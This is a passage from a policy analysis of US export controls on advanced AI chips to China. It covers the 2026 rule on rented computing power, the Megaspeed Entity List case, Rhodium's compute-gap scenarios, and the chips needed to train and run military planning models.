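BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule a year later, again to keep China from obtaining technology to "modernize its military capabilities". The new version also barred companies from sending chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, it didn't expressly cover chips that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one. Chinese companies took this to mean that they could rent chips they couldn't buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers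 of AI chips.

In 2026 Washington relaxed its rules on selling chips to China before it tightened those on renting them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In January BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began considering each application on its merits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a shift from strict exclusion to "managed access".

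The terms in the Federal Register (2026) cap a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number it ships for use in the United States. If Nvidia delivered 800,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 400,000 to China. The seller must also show that the exports won't use factory capacity needed for American orders. Military users may not have the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

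IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that maximum sales would raise China's total processing power more than 250 per cent above its projected 2026 level. It also concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips or what for, so the sales would help military users as well.

The ban on military users also doesn't stop the PLA from using models that civilian companies train on licensed H200s. Neither the forecast nor the ban has been tested much so far, because Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying the chips.

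### The rule on rented chips

A new BIS rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. WilmerHale notes that BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests the government was divided over it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to stop companies from China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips abroad. Under its central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so Alibaba can't avoid the rule by renting through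 a subsidiary in Singapore.

The unit is total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It can do about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. The limit of 12 million TPP is therefore roughly 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

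BIS adds up the computing power that a data centre provides to all Chinese companies. A data centre in Japan that owns 5,000 H100s could rent 600 to a company from Beijing and stay below the limit. If it rented another 200 to a company from Shanghai, it would provide about 12.8 million units in all and exceed the limit. BIS also adds together "linked data centres", which share their work over a network as if they were a single data centre.

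The licence requirement can begin long after the chips arrive. If the Japanese centre bought its chips for local customers and later switched 800 of them to Chinese customers, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer, and the centre would have to apply for a licence. The same rule applies if another company imported the chips or if the foreign data centre's owner is American.

A supplier can't escape the rule by failing to ask questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign. According to Jones Day, the rule also applies when a customer uses the rented chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. It might therefore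 cover some hosted access, such as the services that OpenAI and Google sold to Chinese groups' Singapore subsidiaries, if enough chips outside the United States were involved.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. The data centre may use the chips only to rank, filter or suggest existing content, so a system that generates new content, such as a language model, doesn't qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement. The exemption covers a large part of China's internet industry, but a Chinese drug company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Japan to design medicines still needs a licence.

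### Five countries and a deadline

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some approved companies.

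Data centres that were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider each request individually, using guidance it issued on 1 December. Under the rule, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, operators that carry on without a licence may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to most of them, because they will want to buy Nvidia's next chips.

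BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting. In May 2026, BIS (2026) had reminded exporters that they needed licences for chips going to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, but allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using chips they already had. A court may reject BIS's claim about the 2023 rule, and lawyers also question whether BIS can regulate remote access without a new law from Congress. Operators still have to decide by February whether to apply, probably long before a court answers either question.

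### What the limit allows

The limit is low for anyone who wants to train a frontier model. OpenAI needed about 25,000 graphics chips to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If these were A100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, they totaled about 125 million units, or ten times the limit.

At the speed H100s reach in training, 750 of them would take more than two years to complete a run as large as China's biggest so far, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 6,400. A customer who stays under the limit can still adapt an existing model or train a smaller one. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated more than twice as much as a small order that needed no licence.

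Renting chips to run a finished model is harder to restrict than renting them to train one. Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so a company that spread the run over several data centres would have to connect them. BIS would then probably count them together. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and run thousands of conversations on them without any one centre passing the limit.

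TPP is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs a large model, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about 15 per cent of an H100's TPP but more memory.

Section 744.24 applies to chips bound for foreign data centres, so Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips that never leave the United States.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed listing

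A licence requirement does not by itself stop a buyer who lies. A smuggler can set up a company in a permitted country, order servers supposedly for a local data centre and send them on to China. Mint reported in 2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April.

The most prominent suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities have investigated since 2024 over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the dollar figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records. If half of that money went on chips at $40,000 each, Megaspeed bought about 57,000, more than 70 times the new rental limit.

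Sending chips to China without a licence would be smuggling, but before November many lawyers thought that renting them from Singapore to a Chinese company was legal. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American exports, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses to grant one. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that these companies would help to divert advanced chips. One of the companies is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

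Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. So the omission seems to matter mainly for weaker chips.

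Enforcement was also slow. Commerce officials asked for Megaspeed's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June, but the department did not list Megaspeed until about 18 months after the request. The delay lost much of the time the control was meant to gain, and Moonshot released three major models during it. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly complained about the delay, and Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's inquiry.

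### Two futures for the compute gap

In December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group tried to estimate what better enforcement would achieve. It compared computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, under two American policies.

In one of Rhodium's two scenarios, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces its limits on rented chips, stops most smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium then varied how fast China expands its own chip production.

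| US policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes the most difference if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, more than tripling the American advantage in 2030. If Chinese chipmaking grows fast, strict enforcement raises the advantage from threefold to fivefold.

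Reading the table one column at a time assumes that American policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. Supporters of sales think it does, because controls send customers and money to Chinese chipmakers. If strict enforcement caused fast growth and deals kept it slow, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Enforcement would still have produced a larger gap in 2027, which might be when the gap matters most if AI is improving as fast as Amodei thinks.

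Rhodium's ratios are lower than the sixteenfold advantage that 80,000 Hours reports, probably in part because Rhodium includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium's ratios also describe whole economies rather than armed forces. The PLA could plan a blockade with less than a seventeenth of America's computing power, and a government short of chips can give its armed forces priority.

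### The first reports of delay

Some Chinese developers already expect delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source thought the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months, but expects the wait to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

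The rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. It had been in force for only a week when Reuters published, and existing data centres are allowed to continue until February. One source attributed part of the delay to American companies' defences against distillation. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters. The company claims it performs as well as models three or four times as large. If that is true, better design can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

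The rule may already be affecting suppliers and contracts. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of reports by Reuters and others, says Nvidia has told partners to stop delivering servers to four South-East Asian countries. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It is now looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

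The effect will differ by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other developers do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems built around its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects American models to pull further ahead in the near term.

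### Chips to train a planner and chips to run one

A military headquarters needs very few chips to run a planning model. Z.ai said in 2025 that its GLM-4.5 could run on eight H20s, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. Together, those eight do only slightly more arithmetic than one H100. The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory asked for are about 2 per cent of the new rental limit. They would fit in two servers that one van could carry, and no customs service can be expected to stop every shipment that small.

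The PLA may not need foreign chips to run AI that advises on strategy. Giving each of 100 brigades an eight-chip server would take 800 chips, about 0.1 per cent of the newest-model chips Huawei hoped to make in 2026.

Controls on computing power can do little to keep an existing model out of Chinese headquarters, but they could matter more if the PLA wanted to run models on a very large scale. To use invented figures, suppose the staff in the island example wants to play 1,000 variations of its plan against 100 enemy responses each, and each game takes 40,000 word fragments. If an eight-chip server writes 5,000 fragments a second, one server would need just over nine days, almost all the time the commander has, so the staff could run the study only once. With 94 servers, or about 750 chips, it would have results in under two and a half hours and could update its advice whenever the neighbour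 moved its patrols.

Running millions of copies of an AI model, as Amodei envisions, would take far more chips. If one eight-chip server could run 50 copies at once, a million copies would take 160,000 chips, about a fifth of Huawei's 2026 target. If the army took that many, Chinese companies would have noticeably fewer, so Beijing would have to choose between military and commercial use. But nobody has shown that a million copies give better military advice than a thousand.

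The controls mainly slow the training of better models. This is mainly what people who fear a future AI adviser able to outthink a good general want, since training one would probably take far more computing power than any Chinese company has used so far. The controls also slow Chinese work on medicine, translation and engineering. Washington could hardly avoid this, because the PLA uses the same general models as everyone else, but it means the controls are a very broad way to address a narrow military concern.

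If Moonshot had kept to its usual schedule, Kimi K4 would have arrived around January 2027. A PLA staff ready to use it then would have to plan with K3 for about six more months. That delay could matter a great deal if K4 were much better at planning and a crisis came that spring.
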